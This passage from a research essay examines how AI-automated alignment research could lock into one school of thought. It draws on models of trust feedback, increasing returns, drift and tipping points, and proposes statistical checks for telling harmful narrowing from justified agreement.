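AI agents make paper counts especially unreliable. The programme's agents could keep producing ten agent foundations papers a month after the school's last human member had left. Solow's test would never raise an alarm, and the effective number of schools would stay the same.

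These papers might still be useful, since agents could keep developing a neglected method and a proof is valid whether or not a member of the school wrote it. But an agent that imitates the school's papers may not share the assumptions that made the school's criticism independent. If the programme trained the agent on ratings from iterative alignment researchers, the agent might learn to write about agent foundations in ways those researchers like. Its papers would then add to the count without containing the objections that a member of the school would have raised.

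The organizers should therefore count people and papers separately. They could count only researchers who personally chose the school's questions and are willing to defend the work in front of critics, even if they use agents heavily. If the ten monthly papers continue while the number of such researchers falls from six to none, the programme has lost the people it needs to judge whether those papers are any good.

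## What changes before lock-in, according to the models of it?

Most of the indicators so far detect narrowing only after it has begun. Mathematical models of how groups get stuck suggest that other warning signs may appear earlier. In one kind of model, people and AI systems trust each other so much that they count the same evidence repeatedly. In another, newcomers favor options that are already popular, or small groups die out by chance. In a third, a system takes longer to recover from shocks as it nears a tipping point. Several of these models imply that a field can lose its ability to correct itself while it still looks diverse. Nobody appears to have fitted any of them to alignment research, so they can help researchers choose what to measure but can't be used to estimate how likely lock-in is.

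### Evidence counted more than once

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of $N$ agents, one AI system and $N-1$ people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every agent takes its own noisy measurement. The AI combines the people's current beliefs, and each person combines the AI's belief with their own measurements. People mistakenly treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own earlier beliefs. The AI makes the same mistake with people's beliefs.

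A trust matrix records how much weight each agent gives to every other agent's stated confidence. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other agent, and 1 means trusting it as much as oneself. The AI gives each person a weight of $\lambda_1$, each person gives the AI a weight of $\lambda_2$, and the people do not talk to one another. With the AI listed first and only two people, the matrix is

$$\mathbf{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

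Each further person adds another row and column of the same kind.

The model measures confidence as precision, the inverse of the variance. If $\mathbf{p}_t$ is the confidence that agents have earned from their own measurements, their total confidence $\mathbf{q}_t$ follows

$$\mathbf{q}_{t+1} = \mathbf{p}_{t+1} + \mathbf{W}\mathbf{q}_t$$

The last term is recycled confidence. On each round trip from raters to AI and back, the AI adds up $N-1$ reports, each weighted by $\lambda_1$, and every rater then weights the total by $\lambda_2$. The loop gain, the factor by which one round trip multiplies a shift in opinion, is therefore $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. The threshold for lock-in is a gain of 1.

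The hypothetical programme has twenty raters and one AI, so $N$ is 21. Suppose each rater starts with one unit of confidence and all the trust weights are 0.2. The AI gains $20 \times 0.2 = 4$ units, and each rater gets back $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$. The second pass returns 0.64 units, and the amount soon shrinks to almost nothing. If the trust weights are 0.25 instead, the first pass returns 1.25 units to each rater, the second 1.56, and the fortieth about 7,500. Those 40 passes take 80 steps, during which each rater's own measurements add only 80 units. New evidence then has almost no effect, and the raters' beliefs stay roughly where the early measurements put them.

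Qiu and colleagues show that beliefs converge on the truth with probability 1 if the gain is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is higher. They ran 15 simulations at each of three gains. At 0.9 the group found the truth, at 1.0 it moved towards the truth but became overconfident, and at 1.1 it settled on a wrong value every time. A belief counts as false unless it is exactly right, so a group with a gain above 1 could still lock in a nearly correct belief if its early measurements happened to be good.

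The theorem as printed refers to each agent's private estimate, but the proof concerns the combined belief. The private estimate averages unbiased measurements, so it keeps improving regardless of the gain. This suggests that the programme could check for lock-in by having raters record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A lasting gap between the two judgements would be a sign that recycled opinion is outweighing what the raters find for themselves.

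### How easily a panel could cross the threshold

Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, because with 100 people the trust weights need only exceed 0.1. But this assumes that the AI trusts each person as much in a large group as in a small one. If it instead treats the whole panel as a single source with a total weight of 1, then $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the loop gain is $\lambda_2$. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence, however many people there were. A reward model trained on pooled ratings could behave in either way, so the organizers would have to measure the loop gain because they can't work it out from the number of raters.

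In this model, a loss of trust can reverse lock-in even though evidence alone can't. The proof for changing trust requires the gain to stay above 1 by a fixed margin. If all the trust weights fall from 0.25 to 0.2 after the 40 passes, the gain drops from 1.25 to 0.8. Because $1.25 \times 0.8 = 1$, another 40 passes shrink the echo back to a single unit. The raters' own measurements can then correct the mistake, but only if the raters have kept measuring.

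The model also leaves out sources of correction that Qiu and colleagues mention, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion. Benchmarks like those in Chen and colleagues' study are one such source, but much alignment research has no equivalent.

### Simulated believers and real users

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to see whether beliefs expressed in words behave the same way. The simulated people held opinions on four contested topics from an online debating forum. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which could see the group's beliefs. Another model rated each belief on a scale from 0 to 1. On each of the four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9.

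The instructions may explain much of this. The authority had to choose one of the group's existing beliefs. The simulated people were told that the authority was an expert, and they had to take a clear stance without calling the issue complex. No new evidence arrived during the runs, so the simulations show convergence but not resistance to evidence.

Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in the users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If people and models were reinforcing each other's ideas, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a model trained on newer human data replaced an older one.

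Variety on these subjects fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes, but for one of them the result depended on how variety was measured. Among the most active users, all six measures showed a decline linked to version changes, but only two declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues describe this as early-stage evidence, say they are not certain why the drops occurred, and call for randomized experiments. They also had to assume that WildChat resembles the conversations OpenAI trained on. Even if the drops are real, users who ask about fewer subjects have not necessarily come to hold the same beliefs.

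Falling diversity is an ambiguous sign of lock-in in Qiu and colleagues' own mathematical model, although they treat it as an early sign. The raters come to agree at gains of both 0.8 and 1.25, but they approach the truth at 0.8 and the same error at 1.25. The gain distinguishes the two cases from the start, and later so does confidence that grows faster than the evidence for it.

### When popularity attracts newcomers

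People can also lock in a choice without holding any false beliefs. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studies technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the details. Newcomers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. For someone who prefers B, choosing A pays $a_S + s\,n_A$ and choosing B pays $b_S + s\,n_B$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters and $s$ is the benefit each of them adds. That person will choose A anyway once

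$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}$$

From then on, everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow.

Schools of alignment research could work like this, since a larger school offers more shared tools, jobs and reviewers who understand the work. Suppose only iterative alignment and agent foundations exist, and both start with no members. Each newcomer gets 10 points for joining the school they prefer, plus 0.5 points for each existing member of whichever school they join. Newcomers therefore abandon their preference once the other school leads by more than 20 members.

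Before that point, the lead moves up or down by one at random, like a running count of heads minus tails. On average, it takes $21^2 = 441$ newcomers for either school to get 21 ahead. If that happens at the 441st newcomer, the larger school has 231 members and the smaller one has 210, a split of 52% to 48%. The field has locked in, but the effective number of schools still rounds to 2.00. After another 441 newcomers, who all join the larger school, the effective number is 1.7.

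Reversing the outcome also takes a larger subsidy as the lead grows. At a lead of 21, just over half a point per newcomer would be enough to win back newcomers who prefer the smaller school. At a lead of 462, the subsidy would have to exceed 221 points. Arthur points out that small subsidies cannot re-establish an excluded technology, while large ones may drive out the dominant technology and create the opposite lock-in.

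The first visible sign would be newcomers joining the larger school despite preferring the smaller one. Organizers could look for this by asking applicants which school they would choose if jobs and funding were equal. In the basic model, nobody switches until the threshold, so the sign comes too late. Arthur also considers the case where preferences vary in strength. There, switching begins gradually, with the least committed people, so the survey could give some warning. British economics departments may have encouraged this kind of switching by recruiting people who could publish in mainstream journals.

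All this depends on popularity making a school more attractive. If researchers prefer less crowded areas because more is left to discover there, newcomers join the smaller school and restore the balance. If the benefits of size level off, both schools can survive. No study appears to have measured which of these applies to alignment research.

### How chance alone can lock in a mix

A Pólya urn is a simpler model of the effect of popularity. Someone draws a ball from an urn at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. In the programme, each new rater would join a school with a probability equal to its current share of raters. The first few draws change the shares most. In an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, the first draw changes the red share from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the hundredth changes it by less than one percentage point.

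If the panel grew in this way from its initial 8, 6, 4 and 2 raters, agent foundations would keep 10% of the raters on average. But in any one run its share would settle at a random level, with about a one-in-four chance of ending up below 5%. The urn therefore locks in a mix of schools, without any school having to dominate. The mix gets harder to change as the panel grows because each new rater is a smaller part of the total. Arthur and colleagues also studied nonlinear versions of the urn, which the economist Kenneth Arrow discusses in a *Foreword* to Arthur's book. If a school's chance of attracting a newcomer rises more than proportionally with its share, one school can take over completely.

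Genetic drift, a model from population biology, keeps the size of the group fixed. In each round, all $N$ members are replaced, and each new member copies the school of a randomly chosen member of the previous group. Let $D_t$ be the probability that two different members belong to different schools. Two new members copy the same person with probability $1/N$, in which case they must match. Otherwise, they copy two different people, who differ with probability $D_t$. On average, then,

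$$D_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)D_t$$

With 20 raters, variety falls by 5% a round and halves in about 13.5 rounds, even though no rater favours any school. If a round is a yearly intake of new raters, halving takes more than a decade, but if raters reconsider their views every month after talking to a randomly chosen colleague, it takes just over a year.

Small schools can disappear much sooner. The chance that nobody copies either of the two raters from agent foundations in the first round is $(18/20)^{20}$, or about 12%. Once a school disappears, it can return only from outside, because nobody is left to copy. If each position instead has a 5% chance of going to an outsider, chosen according to the schools' original shares, the long-run average of $D$ is about 0.48, compared with 0.74 at the start and 0 without outsiders. An average of one outside appointment per round therefore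 preserves much of the variety.

Diversity indicators work best under drift, because variety starts to fall immediately. But the 5% figure is an average over many possible histories, and a single panel could easily lose a school before the organizers noticed any trend.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists study systems that change suddenly after long periods of stability, such as a clear lake that turns murky. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) explains why many such systems should recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down. A stable system is like a ball in a valley. As conditions worsen, the valley gets shallower, so the ball rolls back more slowly after each push. At the tipping point the valley disappears, and the ball rolls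 into a different one.

Let $y_n$ be the distance from equilibrium at one observation, $a$ the share of it that remains by the next, and $\sigma$ the typical size of new shocks. If $\varepsilon_n$ is random noise with a variance of 1, then

$$y_{n+1} = a\,y_n + \sigma\varepsilon_n, \qquad \text{Var}(y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}$$

Near the tipping point, $a$ approaches 1, so old shocks accumulate and the fluctuations grow. Autocorrelation also rises, meaning that each observation becomes more like the previous one.

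Suppose random events shift iterative alignment's share of submissions by about two percentage points a month.

| Part of a shock left after a month ($a$) | Time for a shock to halve | Typical fluctuation in share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 month | 2.3 points |
| 0.8 | 3.1 months | 3.3 points |
| 0.9 | 6.6 months | 4.6 points |
| 0.95 | 13.5 months | 6.4 points |

The loop gain plays the role of $a$, because with a gain of 0.8, a shift in opinion is 80% as large after one pass. Measuring how quickly the programme recovers from a small disturbance is therefore one way to estimate its loop gain. Scheffer and colleagues note that such a test can use disturbances too small to push the system past its tipping point.

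The best evidence for critical slowing down comes from controlled experiments. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added predators to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. There is much less evidence for systems that involve people. *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition* (2012) says that researchers had rarely observed such signals in social-ecological systems.

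In this model, lock-in is hard to reverse because restoring the conditions that held just before it is not enough. Scheffer and colleagues give the example of dry land that has lost its vegetation, where bringing the plants back may take more rain than would have kept the last patches alive. Similarly, restoring an earlier budget for agent foundations might not bring the school back if the people who could train newcomers have left.

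### How often the warning fails

False alarms are a serious problem. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, tested the method on three data sets: a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas, and climate records from Antarctic ice. They fitted two models to each data set, one of a stable system and one of a system nearing a tipping point, then generated 500 artificial series from each model. The table shows how well two methods distinguished the two kinds of series. One measures whether variance rises, and the other compares how well the two models fit the data.

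| Data set | Observations | Crashes caught with 5% false alarms: variance | Model fit | False alarms when catching 90% of crashes: variance | Model fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Antarctic ice | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

On two of the three data sets, rising variance did no better than chance at a 5% false-alarm rate. This was close to a best case, because the artificial series followed the kind of tipping point the method assumes. Model fitting did much better on the ice record, but with monthly data the programme would need about ten years to collect 121 observations.

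Historical examples can make the method look better than it is. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations in constant conditions, with no tipping point approaching, and picked out the 266 that collapsed by chance. These were more likely than the rest to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, because reaching zero takes many steps in the same direction. Testing an indicator only on fields that narrowed, such as British economics, could mislead in the same way, so a test also needs fields that looked similar but did not narrow.

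Another researcher suggested that this pattern might at least help forecast collapses that happen by chance. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, reply that the same pattern appears before any unusually large fluctuation, even in a system with only one stable state. Most of those fluctuations do not end in collapse, so researchers cannot use the pattern to tell which ones will.

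Some changes also come without the expected warning. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews models in which a system shifts abruptly without slowing down first, and others in which it slows down but never shifts abruptly. In one model, the variance of a prey population falls before the population collapses. A large external shock can cause a sudden change in a system that was recovering normally. The programme could face such a shock if it replaced all its agents with a new model overnight or if both raters from agent foundations resigned.

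Whether the organizers see a warning also depends on what they measure. In one model of a fish-like population with juveniles, adults and predators, only the number of juveniles showed the warning signs, and only when the shocks affected juveniles alone. Similarly, the programme's overall mix of submissions might look stable while recovery slowed among new raters.

### Why variance can fall and rise at the same time

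The models of trust, popularity and drift imply that variety, meaning the spread across people or ideas at one time, eventually falls. Critical slowing down implies that variance, meaning how much the whole field fluctuates over time, rises. These predictions don't conflict because they concern different kinds of variation.

Both can change for the same reason. Scheffer and colleagues note that the parts of a system often become more correlated before a tipping point. Suppose 20 raters have the same average opinion of benchmark-based research in the long run, and each one's opinion varies from month to month with a variance of 1. If the average correlation between two raters is $\rho$, the expected spread across the panel in any month is $1 - \rho$. The panel's average opinion varies over time with a variance of

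$$\frac{1}{20} + \frac{19}{20}\rho$$

| Correlation between raters | Spread across the panel | Variance of the panel's average over time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

As the raters' scores begin to move together, they differ less within each month, but their average swings more from month to month. A report of "falling" variance is therefore useless unless it is clear whether the variance is between raters or between months. Seeing both changes is more informative than seeing only the narrower spread, because a clearer scoring guide could also narrow the spread but would not normally make the average less stable.

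### Which quantity moves first

| Model | First change | When variety falls |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Loop gain rises above 1, then confidence outgrows evidence | As beliefs converge, whether or not they are true |
| Increasing returns | One school's lead approaches the switching point | Mostly after lock-in |
| Pólya urn | Early arrivals shift the shares | Only if the shares settle at a less even mix |
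| Genetic drift | Variety itself | From the first round, on average |
| Tipping point | Recovery from shocks slows | Possibly not until the sudden shift |

Loop gain can change before variety does because it determines how the field will respond to the next shift in opinion, while variety reflects past shifts. Suppose the programme's loop gain rises to 1.25, and chance then moves iterative alignment's share from 40% to 41%. If that shift grows by a quarter on each pass, it reaches 9.3 points after ten passes. The effective number of schools normally varies between about 3.3 and 3.9, and it would leave that range only after about 11 passes. The gain would have been above 1 the whole time, but measuring it would take a deliberate experiment.

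A recovery test can reveal some weaknesses even when no gain has risen above 1. Under genetic drift, nothing pulls the shares back after a disturbance, so a school that loses two raters will, on average, stay two raters short. In Arthur's model, a lead gained by chance also persists until more chance events reverse it. A panel whose balance never recovers is vulnerable even if its variety looks normal. However, the test does not measure how close the panel is to losing a school, and a lead can persist harmlessly if popularity brings no advantage.

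Fast recovery can also be a sign of lock-in, because a field that has passed a tipping point may settle into a new stable state and return to it quickly when disturbed. In the earlier test of paying for extra agent foundations work, that work's share could therefore drop straight back whether the field was healthy or locked in. To tell these apart, the organizers need to know what the balance was before the agents arrived.

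## How can harmful narrowing be told from justified agreement?

A field may stop arguing because it is stuck or because it has found the answer. Nearly all researchers accept that HIV causes AIDS, and few would call the lack of competing schools of thought a problem. If the hypothetical programme narrows, its organizers need to find out why people agree. Philosophers have proposed conditions under which agreement is evidence of knowledge, and simulations show how a community can agree too soon. Nobody appears to have tested these conditions or simulations on automated alignment research, but together they suggest some practical checks.

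### The case against counting diversity

A sceptic could object that a fall in diversity is no evidence of harm, because scientists converge as they learn, and convergence lowers every measure of diversity.

The first premise is mostly true. *When is consensus knowledge based?* (Miller, 2013) discusses an opposing view from the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who argues that a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical successes. Because that is rare, Solomon considers lasting dissent normal and healthy. Still, scientists do settle many questions.

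The second premise is false as stated. Suppose alignment researchers became convinced that a training method removes deception, because hidden tests, studies of the model's internals and a theoretical argument all supported that conclusion. Raters would disagree less, but the range of methods would be as wide as before. Learning explains a fall in disagreement alone more easily than a fall in both disagreement and the variety of methods.

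A fall in diversity is evidence of harm if harmful narrowing causes such falls more often than learning does. For example, if 80% of harmful episodes and 40% of harmless ones produced a fall of a given size, observing that fall would double the odds of harm. If the two rates were equal, observing it would leave the odds unchanged.

A simulation suggests that a larger fall in diversity could be less harmful than a smaller one. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) modelled 100 research teams, each looking for the best combination of 20 yes-or-no decisions. The value of each decision depended on several others. An AI tool advised on ten of the decisions by passing on the choices of the most successful team. The tool reduced diversity in every setting, by 25% on average. When those ten decisions had little to do with the other ten, moderate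 use of the tool led to better final solutions. When the two sets depended heavily on each other, the tool made little difference or did harm. Diversity fell further in the first case, so judging harm by the size of the fall would have ranked the two cases in the wrong order.

Alignment research is probably closer to the second case. Whether a training method has succeeded depends on what counts as deception and how to detect it, so an agent can't optimize the training separately from those decisions.

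### When agreement counts as evidence

Miller argues that agreement supports a claim when shared knowledge is the best explanation for the agreement. Researchers might instead agree because they were lucky, share a bias, or chose to present a united front. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists signed a consensus report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. Miller proposes three conditions that make these other explanations less likely: the researchers share standards, several lines of evidence seem to agree, and the group is socially diverse. Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree.

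Suppose most researchers in a field are copies of a few AI models, and they agree that a training method has removed deception.

Copies of a model easily meet the condition of shared standards, which rules out agreement in words only, but their readers may not, since the schools disagree about whether a high benchmark score shows that deception is gone. Miller would limit the consensus to what everyone accepts, which here might be only the benchmark score. In the same way, physicists agree on the mathematics of quantum mechanics but not on its interpretation.

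Copies of an AI model can also appear to have several lines of evidence when their behavioural tests, studies of a model's internals and theoretical arguments all point to the same conclusion. Miller uses a thought experiment to show why this isn't enough. Several kinds of study agree that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped fund them all. The studies haven't changed, but the industry's influence may now explain their agreement better than knowledge does. If one AI model designed, ran and interpreted every study, its biases could explain the agreement in the same way.

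Social diversity is the condition that copies of a model fail to meet. If a group blindly follows a guru, its agreement adds nothing to the guru's opinion. Agreement among copies is worth a little more, because each copy can run a new experiment, but they tend to interpret the results in the same way. Assigning them different characters may not help much. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) cites research in which such agents often drifted towards the underlying model's position once they interacted. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that AI agents benefit from working in groups at least as much as human researchers do, and at a lower cost. But its argument relies on the agents having different approaches, which copies may lack.

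Even a diverse group can agree on a mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed excess acid caused stomach ulcers, though the usual cause was a bacterium. Miller attributes the error to several separate influences. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies profited from long-term antacid treatment. Something similar could happen in alignment research if agents favoured benchmark-based work because it dominated their training data, raters favoured it because it was easy to score, and companies favoured it because it helped them release products sooner.

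A consensus that fails Miller's conditions may still be correct, because the evidence behind it may be strong even though the agreement itself adds no support. The organizers should therefore judge the evidence directly and give little weight to how many agents agree.

### Agreeing too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2010 model shows how honest researchers can abandon the better of two options. Imagine doctors choosing between two drugs. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If a doctor's belief about a drug starts with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the estimated success rate after $s$ successes in $n$ trials is

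$$\frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

Doctors are choosing between two drugs, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 50.1% of the time. If a doctor gives the better drug to 1,000 patients, there is about a 46% chance that it will help fewer than half of them. If everyone sees an unlucky run of results, they may all switch to the worse drug, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. When doctors share results only with their neighbours in a ring, it is more likely that some will keep using the better drug. In Zollman's simulations, fully connected groups agreed sooner than rings but were right less often. Stubborn initial beliefs could also protect a group by keeping both options in use for longer. Zollman called this temporary variety transient diversity.

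*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of values. With ten researchers, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. At that rate, if all ten researchers used the better drug and pooled one round of results, the chance of it helping fewer than half their patients would be less than one in a million. Larger groups also had little to gain from a ring. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring was right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

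Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and options that are almost equally good. Even then, they prefer other remedies, such as demanding more evidence before dropping a theory or having some researchers keep exploring the less popular option. For example, Wen and colleagues' directed agents had different starting points but still shared their findings, and they kept exploring and scored higher. Zollman (2025) has since described the relationship between network structure and belief as quite complex, with only a few general lessons.

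In alignment research, sharing results quickly probably does little harm on tasks that are easy to check, such as comparing training methods on a benchmark. It is riskier on questions that are hard to settle, such as whether a theory of goal-directed systems will apply to future AI, because rival approaches may look equally promising for years. A thousand more agents would not help much with these questions if they were copies with the same blind spots.

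Both sets of simulations also assume that the data are unbiased. Suppose a safety method works 52% of the time, but a flawed benchmark records only 49%. However researchers shared their results, more data from that benchmark would make them more certain that the method was worse than a rival that works 50% of the time. In alignment research, biased benchmarks may be a greater danger than unlucky early results.

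### The cost of forcing variety

A programme can also preserve diversity that is worth very little. If agent foundations researchers kept submitting ten papers a month that all repeated a refuted claim, the effective number of schools would stay at 3.6. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a related model in which some researchers promote one view whatever the evidence, and well-connected communities do better than sparse ones. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* summarizes earlier research as finding that diversity helps when a group drops it on reaching consensus, but does harm when someone keeps imposing it.

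Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, measured what it costs to push ideas apart. Their system, DivAlign, suggests one research direction to each member of a group. For each of 95 AI researchers, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote five possible directions and scored how well each one suited that person. The score covered whether the researcher could carry out the work, engage critically with the literature and learn something new. DivAlign then repeatedly chose the researcher and direction with the highest value of

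$$A(r,d) - \lambda \max_{d' \in S} \text{sim}(d,d')$$

Here $A(r,d)$ is how well direction $d$ fits researcher $r$, $S$ is the set of directions already chosen, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for overlap. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, a direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 to one already chosen scores $0.80 - 0.18 = 0.62$. A direction with a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.5 scores $0.75 - 0.10 = 0.65$, so it ranks higher.

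With this penalty, the average similarity between each direction and its closest match fell from 0.663 to 0.608, while average fit barely changed, from 0.774 to 0.773. When Xu and colleagues selected for diversity alone, fit fell clearly. In a pilot study with 24 researchers, directions had an average fit of 0.765 with the researcher they were meant for but only 0.594 with the others, so assigning ideas only to spread people across topics could leave researchers with ideas that suit them less well.

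The moderate penalty appears to reduce fit very little, but this is less certain than it looks from the figures because a language model judged the fit. When a second Claude model scored the same directions, the two models gave the same direction the top score for only 29 of the 95 researchers. Sixteen human researchers preferred DivAlign's sets of ideas more often than those of a simpler system for breadth, distinctness and quality, but they did not compare DivAlign with and without its penalty, and nobody carried out the ideas.

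Organizers can reasonably apply a small penalty for overlap when choosing a programme from submissions that are about equally good. A fixed quota for each school is riskier because it could force them to accept poor work.

### Testing why the field converged

The organizers can start by checking whether the winning approach predicts new results, because success on existing data is not enough. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 simulations in which scientists collected data about an artificial world, built theories and copied parts of one another's theories. The more strongly the scientists favoured theories that seemed successful, the better their theories fitted the data they had collected. But when the theories were tested against the artificial world itself, those from scientists with a stronger preference for success were slightly worse on average.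 Their best quarter were worse, though their worst quarter were better. With a stronger preference for success, scientists who studied the same part of the world also made much more similar predictions.

A fair test therefore needs results that neither the researchers nor their agents have seen. People outside the programme could choose experiments for which the schools expect different outcomes, and each school would record its predictions in advance. The organizers should repeat the test later, because early success may not last. In Fazelpour and colleagues' simulation, AI advice gave even the most capable communities a head start, but they often ended up worse off than similar communities without AI.

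Timing can help identify why diversity declined. A decline that follows a major experiment looks more like learning than one that follows a change of model. But if the programme updates its agents every two months, half of all dates fall within a month after an update, so a single decline soon after an update is weak evidence that the update caused it. The effect of AI may also be too small to detect after one update. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies that found a small homogenizing effect of AI use. Giving the new model to randomly chosen groups first, as with the test for citations, would be more informative than timing alone.

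The reference panel offers another check on the cause of convergence, but its members need access to the evidence. Otherwise, they might keep their views only because they had not seen the results. The organizers could give them the raw results and a description of each experiment, without the agents' interpretation. If the panel also converges, exposure to the agents' arguments is less likely to be the cause.

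Other researchers should try to replicate the main results using unrelated models, since copies of one model share its assumptions. Even models from different companies may have learned from the same literature. A replication is more convincing if a human team also designs a new test, because rerunning the original benchmark would reproduce its flaws.

These checks can disagree because timing and the reference panel help explain why people changed their minds, while prediction and replication help show whether they were right to do so. For example, a new model might start a decline in diversity by finding a sound argument that no human had noticed. If the resulting view predicts new experiments well and survives independent replication, it matters much less that the view came from a model.

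### One decline, two causes

Suppose monthly submissions from the agent foundations school fall from 10 to 2 over half a year, while those from the iterative alignment school rise from 40 to 48. The effective number of schools drops from 3.6 to 3.0. The two schools disagree about whether models that have learned to pass honesty benchmarks will stay honest in unfamiliar situations. Outsiders choose 20 new situations in which the iterative alignment school predicts honesty and the agent foundations school predicts deception.

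In one version of the story, the outsiders run the tests before the decline begins, and predictions from iterative alignment are correct in 16 of the 20 cases. Coin flips would do that well only about once in 170 attempts. Submissions from agent foundations start to fall two months later, and the agents do not change in the meantime. The reference panel sees the raw results and also becomes more confident that the training works. A model from another company and a human team each design their own tests and get similar results. The researchers have good reason to agree about current models. They have learned much less about systems far more capable than today's, so the organizers should keep raters who can judge agent foundations work on such systems.

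In the other version, the decline begins in the month the programme switches to a new model, and no important result appeared in the six months before. When the outsiders run their 20 tests, iterative alignment is right in 11, about what guessing would achieve. The reference panel's views have not changed. Another copy of the agents' model reproduces all ten of the main findings that supposedly favour iterative alignment, but a human team and a model from another company, using new tests, each reproduce only three. Agent foundations was right in only nine of the 20 tests, so the results don't show that it was correct either, but there is little sign that the field learned anything to justify the decline. To check whether the new model caused it, the organizers could randomly assign half of the next few months' projects to the old agents and see whether agent foundations recovers only in those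 projects.

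## Could any of these indicators give the alarm in time?

An alarm is in time if it comes while the field still has experts who disagree with the dominant school and can judge the work that school neglects. In the hypothetical programme, routine monitoring would probably raise the alarm in time if raters' opinions shifted over years, but not if they shifted over months. Deliberate tests, such as planting old proposals among new ones, could give an earlier warning. The delays below are calculated for the hypothetical programme, and most of the evidence on how to monitor comes from factories, hospitals and ecology.

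### How long a fall in disagreement takes to show

Boettiger and Hastings recommend working out the risks of missed changes and false alarms before collecting any data. Suppose the programme's raters give different approve-or-reject verdicts on 30% of submissions. For an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 25%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the organizers need about 1,250 double-rated submissions from before the fall and 1,250 from after it. At 100 a month, each set takes 12.5 months to collect. Detecting a fall to 15% takes only about 120 submissions in each period, or five weeks.

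By the time overall disagreement has fallen five points, half the panel's variety could already be gone. Suppose two raters from the same school disagree on 20% of submissions, and two from different schools on 34%. About 74% of the possible pairs in the initial panel come from different schools, so overall disagreement starts at 30%. In the drift model, chance alone halves that 74% in about 13.5 rounds, and overall disagreement then falls to about 25%.

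| Length of a round | Periods compared | Variety lost by the end | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 12.5 months before the drift, first 12.5 months of it | 47% | about 30% |
| One month | 12.5 months before the drift, second 12.5 months of it | 72% | over 90% |
| One year | First five years of the drift, next five years | 40% | about 70% |

The warning comes late whether rounds are yearly or monthly, but yearly rounds leave far more time to respond. The loss takes about eight years to grow from 40% to 60% with yearly rounds and about eight months with monthly ones.

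Disagreement between schools takes even longer to measure. With the variances assumed earlier, detecting a halving of the school part would take about 32 months of ratings in each period, because few submissions go to two raters from the same school. The organizers could shorten each period to about nine months by giving 50 submissions to four raters each, two from each of two schools, instead of giving 100 submissions to two raters each. Each rater would still score ten submissions a month, but the other 50 submissions would go unrated. Real delays would be longer, because these figures assume bell-shaped scores and a good estimate of each rater's harshness.

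### Checking every month

The organizers don't have to wait for a fixed period to end. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from the usual level until they are too large to be chance. To detect a fall, the organizers compute

$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} - y_t - k)$$

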